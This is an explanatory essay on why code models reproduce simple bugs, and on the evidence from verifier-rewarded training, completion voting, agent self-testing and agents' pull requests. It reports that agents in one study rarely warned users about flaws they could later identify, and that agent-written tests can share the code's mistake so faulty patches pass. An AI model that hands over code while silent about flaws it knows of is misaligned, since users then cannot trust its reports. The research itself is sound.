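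A gap in a test suite is more like the second case, because the same bug passes every time. The comparison is imperfect, since a near-miss in arithmetic is easier to produce than an exact answer, while `p1` is no easier to write than `p2`. So training would put little pressure on a model to produce the JCommon bug, but none to avoid it either.

A proof checker can close some of these gaps by proving that code meets a formal specification for every input. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) used one to reward models during training. On code generation, a model given partial credit for each requirement it proved reached 93.5%, compared with 71.0% for all-or-nothing rewards. Fine-tuning on correct reference solutions gave the worst result, below the model's starting score. Correct examples alone were not enough in this case, although they showed only finished solutions,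 while the other models practised revising failed ones. A specification can also be incomplete, and one that didn't cover unequal shapes would still allow the JCommon bug.

### Reasoning, voting and selection

Guo and colleagues found little sign that written reasoning helped DeepSeek-R1 use evidence in the prompt that it might otherwise have missed. By their similarity score, it produced 192 correct and 178 buggy completions on the 546 faulty lines from Defects4J. Counting only exact matches, it produced 0.86 bugs per fix, no better than GPT-3.5's 0.73. It exactly matched 30% of ordinary lines but only 14% of those that programmers had got wrong.

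The same model did very well with the swapped `len` and `print` functions, where the prompt determined the answer. In Defects4J, it was given only the code above each gap and could not run anything, so it may have lacked the information it needed for some lines. It is also an early reasoning model, so its results are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

Guo and colleagues also tried to improve the output by generating several completions and choosing one. They compared voting, asking a model to pick the best, and using a smaller model they had trained on 103,585 Java patches to recognise faulty lines. When each method chose among completions from seven models, the share of classified results that were correct averaged 51.0% for voting, 48.9% for asking a model and 47.5% for the smaller trained model. The similarity score tends to push such figures towards 50%, so it could have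 hidden some improvement.

If frequency is the problem, voting can make it worse, because it favors whatever the model writes most often. Suppose a model writes the buggy `p1` in 60% of completions and the correct `p2` in the other 40%. A majority of five completions will contain the bug 68% of the time. But at least one of the five will be correct 92% of the time, and a test with two different shapes would find it. Running the code can therefore select the correct version even when the model usually writes the bug.

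### Agents that test their own code

Agents can run a project's tests and write new ones, but a test won't catch a mistake that it shares with the code. An agent that has misunderstood a task may build the same misunderstanding into both. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment on 449 repair tasks with automatically generated tests. Of the initial patches that passed those tests, 50 of 229 (22%) from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33%) from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Both models are now old.

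Even newer agents can struggle to write a test that exposes a simple bug. *WitnessGym* (2026) includes 400 cases with a reversed condition, which has the same effect as a missing exclamation mark. An agent had to write a test that revealed the bug, and in the main comparison it was told which code runs on the way to the faulty condition. Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of cases when that code was short and 52% when it was long. An agent has to set up every earlier step correctly before the faulty condition makes a difference.

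Reviewing code without running it also finds some mistakes. Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review flawed code that the agents had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average. They had rarely warned the user about the flaw when they handed the code over, and GPT-6 Astra never had. A separate review step might therefore catch many copied flaws, but these figures don't show how many false alarms it would raise or how often the agents would repair the flaw correctly.

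Searching a whole project is much harder than reviewing one new function. In *PROBE* (2026), the best of ten models found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers later fixed, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched one of those bugs. Some of the other reports described real bugs that nobody had fixed. The models reported wrong arithmetic and comparisons more often than maintainers fixed them, so they look for simple bugs, but not necessarily the ones that matter to maintainers.

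### Mistakes in agents' pull requests

A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) describes a widely used collection of 33,596 pull requests from five agents, submitted to projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The collection ends in August 2025, so it predates all the agents that Sun and colleagues tested.

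*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, and found no increased risk from agents' accepted pull requests compared with people's. This method misses bugs that nobody has fixed yet, and the finding does not cover pull requests that maintainers rejected as faulty.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) summarises earlier research, including a study that found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. Another study, by Rahman and Shihab, found that programmers changed agents' code less often than human code, but that a larger share of those changes were corrections. Agents' code may have been changed less often because it had fewer bugs or because fewer people looked at it.

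A change can also pass its tests and cause failures much later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that updated a scheduling library for Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one, but left out a shared name that the developers' version had defined. Code that developers added later relied on that name, so 8 of 10 tests for an unrelated task failed.

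Nobody seems to have published a count of simple bugs in agents' pull requests. Researchers could make one by applying Karampatsis and Sutton's mining method to agent-written and human-written code from the same projects. They would need to compare code of the same age, because people have had more time to find bugs in older code.

### Does reinforcement learning remove the preference or hide it?

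If reinforcement learning removes a model's preference for a faulty line, the line should become unlikely wherever it is wrong. If it only masks the preference, the line should become unlikely on tasks like those used in training but return elsewhere. The formula above allows either result, since training changes the odds only where the reward distinguishes the faulty line from the correct one. The effect on other tasks depends on how the model generalises.

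Sun and colleagues' results are compatible with masking. The agents could write safe code and often identify the flaw afterwards, but flawed code nearby was enough to bring the mistake back. When asked why they wrote the code that way, they cited similar flawed code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation may not give the real cause, but here it agrees with the experiment. However, the agents may just have learned to follow a project's conventions, which would produce the same result without any hidden preference from pretraining.

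A direct test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could measure the probability of each known bug and its fix, first with the original code as context and then with code containing a similar mistake. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes copies of a model to make a chosen output more or less likely before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers could do the same with a simple bug, then train all the copies with the same rewards. If the copies' bug rates became equal on the training tasks but differed again on code that the tests had never reached, reinforcement learning would not have removed the original preference.
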